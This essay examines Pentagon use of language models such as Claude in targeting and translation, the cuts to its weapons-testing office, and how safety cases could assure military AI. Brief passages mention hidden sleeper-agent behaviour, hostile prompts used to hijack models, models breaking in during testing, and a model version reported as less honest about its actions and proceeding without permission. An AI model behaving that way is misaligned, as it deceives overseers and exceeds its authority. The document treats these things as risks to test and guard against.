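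The opposite mistake killed many more people in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had better information than the crew who overruled it. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The official US investigation found, more narrowly, that Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending fighter.

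Neither system was a language model, and we can't use disasters to estimate how often people catch a system's errors, because false alarms that crews ignore go unreported. But the cases do show that a person with the authority to refuse a recommendation may lack the time or information to use that authority well.

### What happens when reviewers run out of time

Khlaaf told Amanpour and Company that the military hopes to select 1,000 targets an hour with Maven, and that it claims a cell of 20 people can replace an operation that once needed 2,000. If all 20 did nothing but review targets, and each target had only one reviewer, each reviewer would have 72 seconds per target.

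In a hypothetical example, twenty people review a model's recommendations, one in ten of which is wrong. A proper check against the original sources takes six minutes and catches 90% of errors, so together the reviewers can do 200 an hour. They approve or reject everything else at a glance, which takes almost no time and catches 20% of errors.

| Recommendations per hour | Checked properly | Errors caught | Wrong recommendations approved per hour |
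|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 90% | 2 |
| 400 | 50% | 55% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 34% | 66 |

Recommendations increase fivefold but wrong approvals increase 33-fold, even though the model and the reviewers are as good as before. Real reviewers might do better by giving the full check to the most doubtful cases. They could do worse if fatigue makes the full checks less reliable too.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says that humans will always make the final decisions and that AI tools cut work that took hours or days to seconds. His staff could use the time saved to check the tools' output. Whether they do depends on what commanders ask for, and Khlaaf argues that the companies are selling speed itself as the advantage.

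### What the Pentagon's own standard requires

The Pentagon's system safety standard supports Anthropic on the principle, because its control categories require somewhat less analysis of software whose advice passes through several independent safeguards than of software that acts alone. But where a mistake could kill, the advisory software still needs in-depth safety tests, and a reviewer who can't check its advice independently adds little protection. A person's signature alone therefore wouldn't justify a lighter assessment.

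### Reported use in Gaza

The best-known accounts of hurried approval come from Gaza, and they conflict. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) quotes a social media post in which journalist Jacob Ward wrote that Israel approved killings in 20 seconds and accepted a 10% error rate. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender, an Israeli system, reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

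A Washington Post investigation describes rules that would have weakened review even without time pressure. According to the summary in The Progressive's *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026), an opinion piece by a campaigner, the Israeli military normally required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a target, but cut this to one at the start of the war and at times required only confirmation that the target was male. A check of sex alone would miss every man listed by mistake. If 90 of 100 wrongly listed people were men, it would catch at most 10. That is close to the catch rate on which Khlaaf's argument depends, but the army's rules would have produced it even without automation bias.

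Those accounts concern systems that aren't language models. Khlaaf described a language model example to Democracy Now!, drawn from an Associated Press investigation. By her account, Israeli forces used a model to translate intercepted Arabic, and people ended up on a target list because it confused "payment" with "payload". Somebody caught the error, but Khlaaf doesn't say who, or whether an ordinary check revealed it. The case therefore shows that people can catch such mistakes, but not how often they do.

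### Reported use against Iran

Senior American officials have openly acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Claude's part is less certain. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that Claude analysed data inside Maven and helped generate around 1,000 prioritised targets on the first day. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, citing the Washington Post, attributes the pace of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours partly to AI.

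The fact that 1,000 targets were proposed doesn't show how many were struck or how many proposals people rejected. The pace also doesn't show that anyone approved a strike in seconds. If 20 reviewers divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked for 24 hours without sleep, they would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon has not published the full range of uses for the companies' models. It also mentions reports that Claude was used in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger targeting system. A wrong target could therefore come from a sensor,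 an old database, another program or a person, as well as the language model.

There is even less evidence about results. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which had increased. This counts against claims that AI has already made strikes safer for civilians. It doesn't show that the software caused the increase, because the United States also carried out many more strikes in Somalia from 2017, under looser rules. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars and the AI Now Institute, is useful for understanding how errors might pass through six stages of an attack, but the attack it describes is fictional.

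### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. Reports point to an outdated classification of the building as a military target. Hehir (2026), who opposes military AI and treats the strike as a warning about faulty intelligence, writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that people have mainly blamed human error. The Progressive says the strike "was said to be AI-assisted". Khlaaf, who has good reason to cite the strike as a model failure, told interviewers in March and August that it was unclear whether AI had played a part.

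Critics therefore shouldn't count Minab as a proven error by Claude or any other model. It does show a weakness in human review that has little to do with automation bias. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, a model may repeat the mistake, and an alert reviewer who checks the recommendation against the same database will find a match. More time wouldn't help unless the reviewer also had a separate source, such as a recent satellite image, and a reason to look at it.

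After such a strike, it may be impossible to find out what happened. Hehir reports that when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that killed civilians, the Pentagon said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. Khlaaf thinks militaries use this uncertainty to avoid responsibility. She has no direct proof of intent, but she is right that recording when a recommendation comes from AI is simple engineering. The Pentagon needs those records, as well as records of which recommendations people rejected and which later proved wrong, to work out how many of a model's errors its staff catch.

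## Who tests the models independently?

Records of a model's mistakes are most useful to an evaluator with no stake in a good result. For major weapons, US law gives that role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether systems work in realistic combat conditions. There is no real equivalent for language models. An August 2026 analysis in War on the Rocks, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, concludes that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale the Pentagon needs.

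Congress created the test office in 1983 after a series of scandals, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. A supplier normally tests its own product first, and the Army, Navy or Air Force then runs trials with ordinary troops. For a major program, the director must approve the plan for those trials and report afterwards to the secretary of defense and Congress, so the service that wants the weapon is not the only judge of whether it works. The law also bars the supplier's employees from the trials unless they would help run the system in a war.

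### What the test office lost

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to stop any work the law didn't require. He cited an internal review that found redundant functions, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel*.

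Sources give different figures for how many people the office had before. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 82 civilians and 12 military staff worked there. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter from lawmakers that gives 126 authorised civilian posts and cites the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the team figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89.

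| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

On these figures, the office had about half its former posts by January 2026. The cyber team, whose work is probably the most relevant to attacks on a language model, was almost back to its former size.

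The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributes to several factors, including the staff cuts. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, sometimes in fields they didn't know. A halt to contract work disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, whose rank had put them on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapon programs.

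GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, and much of its evidence comes from the testing office's own staff. Former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) that the cuts might weaken the Pentagon's second opinions without affecting safety. Others warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* that weapons might reach troops sooner but without critical independent oversight.

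Halving the office may matter less for language models than Khlaaf implied when she told DefenseScoop that the cut "speaks for itself". The office concentrates on weapon programs, and the four AI contracts of 2025 were for prototypes, so even a fully staffed office might never have tested those models. In February 2026, it also covered only 15 of the Pentagon's roughly 110 fast-track programs. Part of the gap in AI testing therefore probably predates Hegseth's cuts.

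By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had also removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. It said enemies could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from them, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, an Arabic summary of an article in Responsible Statecraft. That is a poor reason to withhold 25 years of reports, many of which must concern faults the services have since fixed, though it would be a reasonable worry about a report that describes how to defeat a radar.

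### From Task Force Lima to Mystic Depot

The Pentagon has worked on language models since August 2023, when the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO. Its job was to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI (CDAO, *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, 2024). Over 12 months, Harper reported, the task force examined hundreds of tasks that AI might speed up and sorted them into 15 areas. It warned about hallucinations, but it mostly looked for ways to use the technology.

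On December 11, 2024, the Pentagon closed Task Force Lima and replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell. The task force had recommended that the department keep trying out generative AI rapidly, and the new cell got $100 million to start, according to the defence association AFCEA. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* describes a three-step process in which the cell tries out a promising tool, decides whether it is useful and can be scaled up, and then buys it for wider use. Such an experiment can show that analysts like a tool and work faster with it, but finding out how often it misleads them would require deliberately counting its errors.

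The Pentagon does have guidance on testing. On the day the task force closed, the CDAO released its "GenAI Toolkit" for managing the risks of generative AI. The office has also published test frameworks that cover how an AI component behaves inside a larger system and how that system performs in real operations. This is the right scope, because a language model in a targeting cell is only one part of a longer chain.

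Test results are hard to find. In February 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave Scale AI a one-year contract for a framework to measure how well language models perform military support tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Neither appears to have published error rates from that work. Scale AI's staff later produced MA-Bench, a research benchmark that didn't test the model versions the Pentagon uses.

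The most recent military test figures that War on the Rocks could find are from 2024 and concern object recognition. In evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84% of the time. The figures are useful because the same evaluations tested both the software and the analysts. But they don't cover Claude or ChatGPT, and Maven's software may have improved in the two years since.

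In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build a system for testing AI models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system should work with any supplier's model, simulate failing networks and try to hijack the model with hostile prompts. It should also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. That comparison could show how much a human reviewer improves the result, a question on which Khlaaf and Anthropic disagree.

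The effort, called Mystic Depot, also sought government-defined benchmarks for secret and top secret work. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* lists requirements that the tests be valid, reliable and resistant to gaming. A safety engineer would agree with almost all of this. But the Pentagon asked for proposals eight months after signing the four contracts, and it doesn't appear to have published any results from the project.

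#### The office for responsible AI

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is the closest thing the Pentagon has to an internal checker for AI. In February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), which covers an October GAO report. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. The council of people responsible for this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

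The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Three people couldn't test them all and weren't expected to. The services and agencies are supposed to put the principles into practice themselves, and the division would mainly help them do so consistently.

The division wouldn't be independent even with a full staff. The CDAO leads AI adoption across the Pentagon, and its officials told GAO that the division's task was to accelerate adoption by building trust through testing. Since August 2025 the CDAO has reported to Emil Michael, who also negotiates with the AI companies. The director of the test office reports to the secretary and Congress and has no duty to get more weapons into use. Officials who must promote a tool can still test it honestly, but they will be less receptive to a bad result.

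### How did the Pentagon vet the four models?

When DefenseScoop asked in 2025 what had been done to show that the models could be trusted for military tasks, a defence official said the Pentagon would assess them during prototyping and make sure that deployments complied with security policies and executive orders. The official mentioned no completed test and declined to answer follow-up questions. The Pentagon probably awarded the contracts before it had assessed the models for its own uses, though the official didn't say so.

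When Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, he refused to discuss sensitive details but felt he owed the public an account of testing. He wished the official had said whether the companies had given the government their model weights. With the weights, the government could do far more than send questions to a model. Anthropic told DefenseScoop it doesn't share its weights.

Testers can run the most basic check without a model's weights, by sending it 3,000 intercepted messages and counting the dangerous errors in its answers. The weights matter more for checking whether someone has planted a "sleeper agent" in the model, a concern Khlaaf raised. A sleeper agent is hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, and testers who can only ask the model questions may never create those conditions. With the weights, they could also look inside the model, although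 researchers have no method that reliably finds such behaviour.

Khlaaf added that proper tests and risk assessments usually take much more time than the Pentagon had spent on these contracts. She also warned that even experiments can do harm. If a company trains a model further on secret military data, for example, someone without clearance might later extract some of that data from its answers, even if the model has never been used in an operation.

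### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth made speed the Pentagon's official priority in the AI strategy he signed on January 9, 2026. In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", he ranks delay as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns faster will win. He also orders the CDAO to measure how quickly the strategy's main projects deploy AI and report the results monthly. The strategy doesn't require a matching report on how often the systems are wrong.

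The Department of War (2026) also published an instruction to "eliminate blockers" to several things, including "test and evaluation and certification". Critics read this as calling testing a blocker. It could also mean removing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so the critics are probably right.

Hegseth asked for measures of how AI systems affect missions and for constant field experiments, with user feedback within days. This approach works well for finding out that a tool is slow or confusing, but much less well for catching a dropped "not" in a translation, because the user sees a fluent English sentence and has no reason to complain.

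The strategy also requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves enough time for testing only if the tests are ready before the model is released, which makes a project like Mystic Depot more urgent. With 3,000 test messages and agreed answers already prepared, checking a new model's output at ten minutes per message would take 500 hours, or about three weeks for four people. A task that required 30,000 checks at the same rate would need about 30 people for a month. The Pentagon would also have to test how its staff work with the new model.

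#### The case for moving fast

Officials argue that caution can also do harm. When Hegseth cut the test office, he said it was slowing delivery of the best systems to troops. Michael has said that the military has historically underused AI, as Annett and Giordano recount in *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*. If a model would spot an ambush that tired analysts miss, each month spent testing it could lead to deaths. A new model may also make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, so a slow review can keep a worse model in service.

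Testers can work alongside a rapid deployment when people are already dying. The Pentagon rushed heavily armoured trucks into service to protect American troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the test office found faults that led to improvements. In a 2025 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, lawmakers say that more than 2,000 lives were saved as a result, though most of the credit probably belongs to the trucks rather than the tests.

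Officials can also point out that the strategy doesn't suspend the law. It creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that may waive only "non-statutory" requirements, meaning those Congress hasn't written into law, so the tests Congress requires for major weapon programs still apply. Decision support has much less protection because most of its rules, including the system safety standard, are the Pentagon's own. Even Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons is policy, not statute. Hegseth also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

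Officials told Semafor that the military should make decisions about using AI in war, as it does with any other technology or weapon the Pentagon buys (Albergotti, 2026, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*). This is a strong argument against letting a supplier veto an operation, but it also supports independent testing, because the Pentagon doesn't normally rely on a missile maker's own claims about accuracy.

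Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September, Michael was suggesting that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms. Competition may well help with faults that customers notice, such as slow answers, but it will help less if a model puts a target on the wrong street and nobody traces the error back to the model.

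### What the contracts schedule

The contract papers that The Intercept published in September 2026 describe a lot of contact between the companies and the Pentagon, but the legible parts contain little about independent tests. Besides the performance briefings, whose contents the suppliers would choose, all four companies agreed to join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google was also to run seminars on responsible AI use.

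The government blacked out the descriptions of products and services added in later versions of the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also withheld the passages on oversight and testing in OpenAI's February agreement, which is at issue in the dispute over "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon hasn't shown any proper tests, but outsiders can't rule them out because the redacted parts might contain them.

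One legible provision could make independent testing harder. The Pentagon may give developers its "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases", meaning sets of test questions based on military work, presumably so that they can improve their models for that work. But once a developer has seen the questions, a high score may show only that the model was trained on them. The Pentagon would need to keep a separate set that no developer has seen.

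#### Companies forecasting their own risks

The "risk forecasting" clause, which Khlaaf calls a conflict of interest, has the companies predict dangers that future models could create. The stated reasons are that the leading AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and that their help will let the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

Khlaaf wants independent assessors to test the models. She says AI companies' forecasts have so far offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or a threat to human existence. Warnings about an arms race give the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI, while it might buy less if companies warned about mistranslated Arabic. She also cites the 2026 break-ins by models being tested as a reason to doubt the companies' competence.

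There is a good argument for asking the developers anyway, because they know what went into their training data, which faults their staff have found and what the next model will probably be able to do. An outsider might need months to discover a weakness that a company engineer could describe in five minutes. The clause also concerns future models and features, so it doesn't by itself let a company certify the product it is selling now.

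The US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers to do it all. Investigators later criticised how that arrangement worked for the Boeing 737 MAX, partly because the agency didn't fully understand what it was approving. A developer's forecast is similarly useful to a buyer with enough expertise to question it. The Pentagon, with three people in its Responsible AI Division, may not always have had that expertise.

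Khlaaf goes too far if she means that the companies' forecasts are worthless because the companies have a stake in them. Safety engineers routinely rely on suppliers' hazard analyses, but they also have someone else check them. The public record here shows no such check.

### Congress, auditors and European law

Congress has tried to protect the test office. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary of defense to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 that GAO's audit showed he wasn't meeting this requirement. Congress had also asked for a report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of passing its 2026 spending act, but the office hadn't delivered it by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

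The same authorisation act also ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, with a deadline of June 2027, almost two years after the four contracts. The White House's June 2026 memorandum made assurance a priority but, as War on the Rocks points out, named no office to do the work and provided no money for it.

On September 21, 2026, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in a letter that they were increasingly concerned about agencies putting adopting AI ahead of "effective governance". Such letters can embarrass officials but can't force them to answer. Congress has more power through its control of the budget, but it needs a majority to use it.

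GAO can see documents that the public can't, and most of the reliable numbers about the Pentagon's capacity to test come from its reports. But its auditors examine whether an agency has the staff, rules and plans to do its job. They don't measure how often Claude gets a name wrong, and they can't make the Pentagon follow their advice. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, such as involving testers earlier. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Lawmakers said in August that the Pentagon hadn't yet acted on any of the recommendations.

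Another GAO report found that the Pentagon wasn't prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases, including which contract terms on testing had worked, because no policy required it. An official negotiating the next contract may therefore have to work out from scratch how to require an error rate. Fixing this would cost less than fixing most of the other problems in the dispute.

European law offers no outside check on military use either. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a model to hospitals must still comply with the Act for those sales, but an army can use a version built only for defence that doesn't meet the Act's accuracy requirements. Constantin concludes that a European developer that objected to a military use could rely only on its contract.

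## What would adequate assurance of a military language model look like?

Even a fully staffed test office would have to decide what to test a language model for. Engineers probably can't certify Claude or ChatGPT for military work in general, because nobody can list everything that such work would involve. They have a much better chance of certifying a model for one narrow task, especially if a person or a simple program can recognise its mistakes. The critics' demand for certification is therefore realistic for some military uses but not yet for others.

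### Why language models are hard to certify

Testers check ordinary software against a specification that defines the correct output for each kind of input. No specification could define the correct translation of every letter a language model might be given, and two good linguists will often disagree about how to translate the same one. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who have long worked on critical systems such as flight controls, describe the usual test of correctness for such open-ended work as "I know it when I see it" in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). Engineers can still specify part of the job, for example by requiring that every number in the original appears in the translation.

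The possible inputs also vastly outnumber any set of tests. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but testers can try only a tiny share of the sensible ones. Bloomfield and Rushby add that language models contain "huge numbers of individually rare defects", which would make them hard to repair one fault at a time. If a model had 10,000 defects that each spoiled one answer in a million, about 1% of its answers would be wrong. A test of 3,000 questions would reveal about 30 wrong answers, nearly all with different causes, and fixing the defects behind them would only reduce the error rate from 1% to 0.997%. This example is probably too pessimistic, because retraining can fix whole families of mistakes at once, though it can also create new ones.

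Evidence about one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. When engineers change ordinary software, they can often trace which parts the change affects and retest those, but retraining can alter settings throughout a language model. The newer model may also be worse. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed in two areas from GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month earlier. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's tests caught these problems before release, but a buyer relying on the older model's results would have missed them.

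Suppliers may also withhold the model's weights, as Anthropic does. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a partial workaround, in which a manufacturer bases its safety argument on arguments from the makers of its components. A defence contractor could use a developer's argument in the same way without holding the weights, but it would still have to trust the developer's evidence or send someone to inspect it.

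### Narrow uses and simple guards

Approving the model for one job is the easiest way to narrow what assurance must cover. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, includes this limit in its central claim that the system must achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". A military team would have to write down the permitted languages, documents, users and purposes, and test the model under those conditions.

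A language model will attempt almost anything, so an office with a translation tool may soon start asking it which people in the documents look dangerous. The team can prevent much of this by giving staff no box for typing questions and by blocking other languages. It's much harder to stop someone from using a finished translation for a purpose nobody assessed.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) propose relying on the model as little as possible. They consider traditional assurance infeasible for AI because it requires engineers to understand a critical component almost completely. They would instead treat the model as untrusted and surround it with simpler components, called guards, that check its output. They contrast this "safe use of AI" with attempts to make the AI itself safe.

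Suppose a model plans routes for a supply drone. An ordinary program could compare each route with a map and reject any that leaves the permitted area. Engineers can verify that program by established methods, and it blocks these routes whatever caused the model's mistake.

This works less well when the guard has to interpret images or text. A program can check a route with a map and some geometry, but it would need AI to tell from a photograph whether a building is a school. Similarly, simple software can detect a missing number in a text but not that "will attack" should have been "will not attack".

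Bloomfield and Rushby accept that guards may then need AI, and want them to be different from the main model and demonstrably more reliable. This condition is hard to meet, because an army that had a clearly more reliable translator would probably use it for the translations. Checking can be easier than translating, though, so a program that only looks for negatives lost in translation might qualify. The team could also run the model several times on slightly different versions of a text and send disagreements to a linguist, but this would miss any mistake the model makes every time.

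It is hard to say what a guard would check in open-ended planning. A program can confirm that a plan uses only the available trucks, but not that the enemy will behave as the plan assumes.

### Recording doubts and retesting

A safety case can make such assumptions visible. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that each step in the case should be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the supporting claims are. "We tested the tool thoroughly, so it is accurate" fails this requirement. The engineers would also have to claim that the test messages resemble the real ones, and support that claim with evidence. Reviewers can record objections as defeaters.

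Khlaaf has worked on such methods herself. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) applied a framework of claims, arguments and evidence to machine learning and autonomous systems. She has thus long treated AI assurance as a practical engineering problem, although the paper came out before armies were buying large language models. The method can record only the doubts that its users think of. It also requires skilled reviewers, and the Pentagon has few people assigned to checking AI.

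Each new version of the model would need new evidence, but repeated testing gives a supplier more chances to pass by luck. A test with 95% confidence passes a model whose error rate is exactly at the limit about one time in 20. If a supplier submits 14 such versions and testers use fresh questions each time, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by counting failed attempts and requiring stronger evidence from later ones. It could also keep a tested version for longer, but its staff would then have to put up with that version's known faults.

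### A safety case for captured documents

Suppose an army seizes thousands of typed pages in two languages and has too few linguists to read them all. A model drafts English translations, and the linguists decide which pages matter. An invented safety case for this tool might have the following top claim:

*When trained linguists use this version of the tool on typed pages in the two named languages, no more than one page in 1,000 leaves their desks with an undetected dangerous error, whether they pass it on or set it aside.*

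An error is dangerous if it changes who, where, when or how many, reverses the meaning of a sentence, or leaves out a warning. Three claims support the top claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool accepts only typed pages in the two languages, and a linguist decides what happens to each page | Tests with handwriting and other languages, and an inspection of the ordinary software that controls access |
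| No more than one draft page in 100 contains a dangerous error | About 300 representative pages with no dangerous error, each checked against translations by two linguists |
| The linguists catch at least nine in ten dangerous errors | A trial with 200 planted errors, of which the linguists miss no more than 12 |

If one draft page in 100 has a dangerous error and linguists miss one in ten of those errors, one page in 1,000 goes out with a dangerous error. The draft error rate and the linguists' miss rate are each established with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. If the test of the drafts turned up one dangerous error, it would need about 470 pages to support the first rate with 95% confidence. The planted errors used to test the linguists must also be about as hard to notice as the model's own.

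An objection to the third claim could defeat the whole case. In the trial, linguists look for errors and compare every draft with the original, but in daily work they may read only the English and set aside pages that look dull. A page could look dull because the model left out the one sentence about a planned attack. If linguists set aside 80% of pages this way and caught none of the errors in them, about eight pages in 1,000 would contain an undetected error, eight times the limit.

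The army could respond by adding a guard that searches each original for listed names, places and words for weapons, and sends any match to a linguist even if the draft looks harmless. The guard would still depend on software that converts scanned pages into text, and it would miss code words. Linguists should therefore also read a random sample of the discarded pages in full. They would need to read about 3,000 without finding a dangerous error to show that fewer than one in 1,000 discarded pages has one. If they find too many errors, the claim is false, and the army has to change the tool or stop using it to discard pages.

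### A ban on generative AI in weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a 2025 paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Missy Cummings calls on governments to prohibit the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon". Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, would keep the ban until researchers can predict when models are likely to hallucinate and developers have access to realistic test sites. She doesn't expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations.

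Cummings's proposal is much broader than Anthropic's red line. She considers generative AI unready for weapons systems "even as an assistive tool" and would keep it out of targeting, which would probably rule out Claude's reported role in proposing targets. Human supervision doesn't resolve her concern, because she expects automation bias in operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure. Cummings has ties to military technology herself. The Office of Naval Research partly funded the paper, and she had advised a Palantir committee on privacy and civil liberties.

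She draws much of her evidence from self-driving cars, because federal rules require companies to report their crashes. Some cars have braked hard for objects that weren't there and been hit from behind. These false detections have caused about twice as many crashes as failures to detect real objects. Nobody knew how common the problem was until companies collected data on the road. The comparison with language models is imperfect because, as she notes, the cars didn't yet use generative AI. But it shows that real conditions can reveal faults that earlier tests missed.

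Her figures for language models are older, including a success rate of about 12% for GPT-4 when planning without much human help and a hallucination rate of 28.6% in scientific writing. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these numbers are weak evidence about the models the Pentagon uses now.

Cummings's argument about prediction doesn't depend on those figures, but its standard is stricter than the one engineers usually apply. Engineers accept a bearing without knowing when it will break, as long as they know how often similar bearings break. Cummings has a good reason to want a stricter standard for weapons, because an error rate measured in calm conditions may not hold in battle.

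Cummings discusses a serious objection to her own proposal, that a ban could delay the improvements that would justify lifting it. These systems mature through real-world use, and simulation alone probably can't reveal all their faults. She proposes test ranges paid for by government and industry and a national research programme on hallucinations, though she admits that the ranges would be very expensive.

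In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article that Cummings criticises, Elbaum and Panter wrote that human control is "often more nominal than real" and that AI should operate without excessive human intervention once shooting starts. Khlaaf also thinks human control is often nominal, but she takes this as a reason not to rely on the AI.

A ban is much easier to check than an error limit, because inspectors only have to find out whether a system contains a language model, not measure how often it fails. But it is hard to decide which systems count as weapons. Cummings wants to exclude generative AI from any system that could "directly or indirectly" cause injury or death. She lists translation among the "benign supportive tasks" but also cites hallucinations in translation and transcription, and a mistranslated letter can lead to a strike. A government adopting her proposal would have to decide whether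 it also covers tools that translate captured documents.

Cummings's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), written for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons but recommends rigorous testing of AI-enabled weapons in general "rather than outright bans."

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has recently moved towards the language of safety engineering. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system reinforces whatever scores well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges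 that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each more capable generation of models brings new complexity.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for alignment, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should clean up training data, avoid rewarding models that game their tasks, and attack their own test environments to find ways a model could get out. They should also keep tamper-proof records of what the models do. A monitoring system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it does harm.

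The Indian Express also reports that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover the use of a model inside OpenAI or by customers. A complete safety case could therefore show that a model is unlikely to break out of its training environment but give an army no information about how well the model translates Arabic. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) likewise ties a safety case to a given context, so the Pentagon would need a separate one for a military headquarters.

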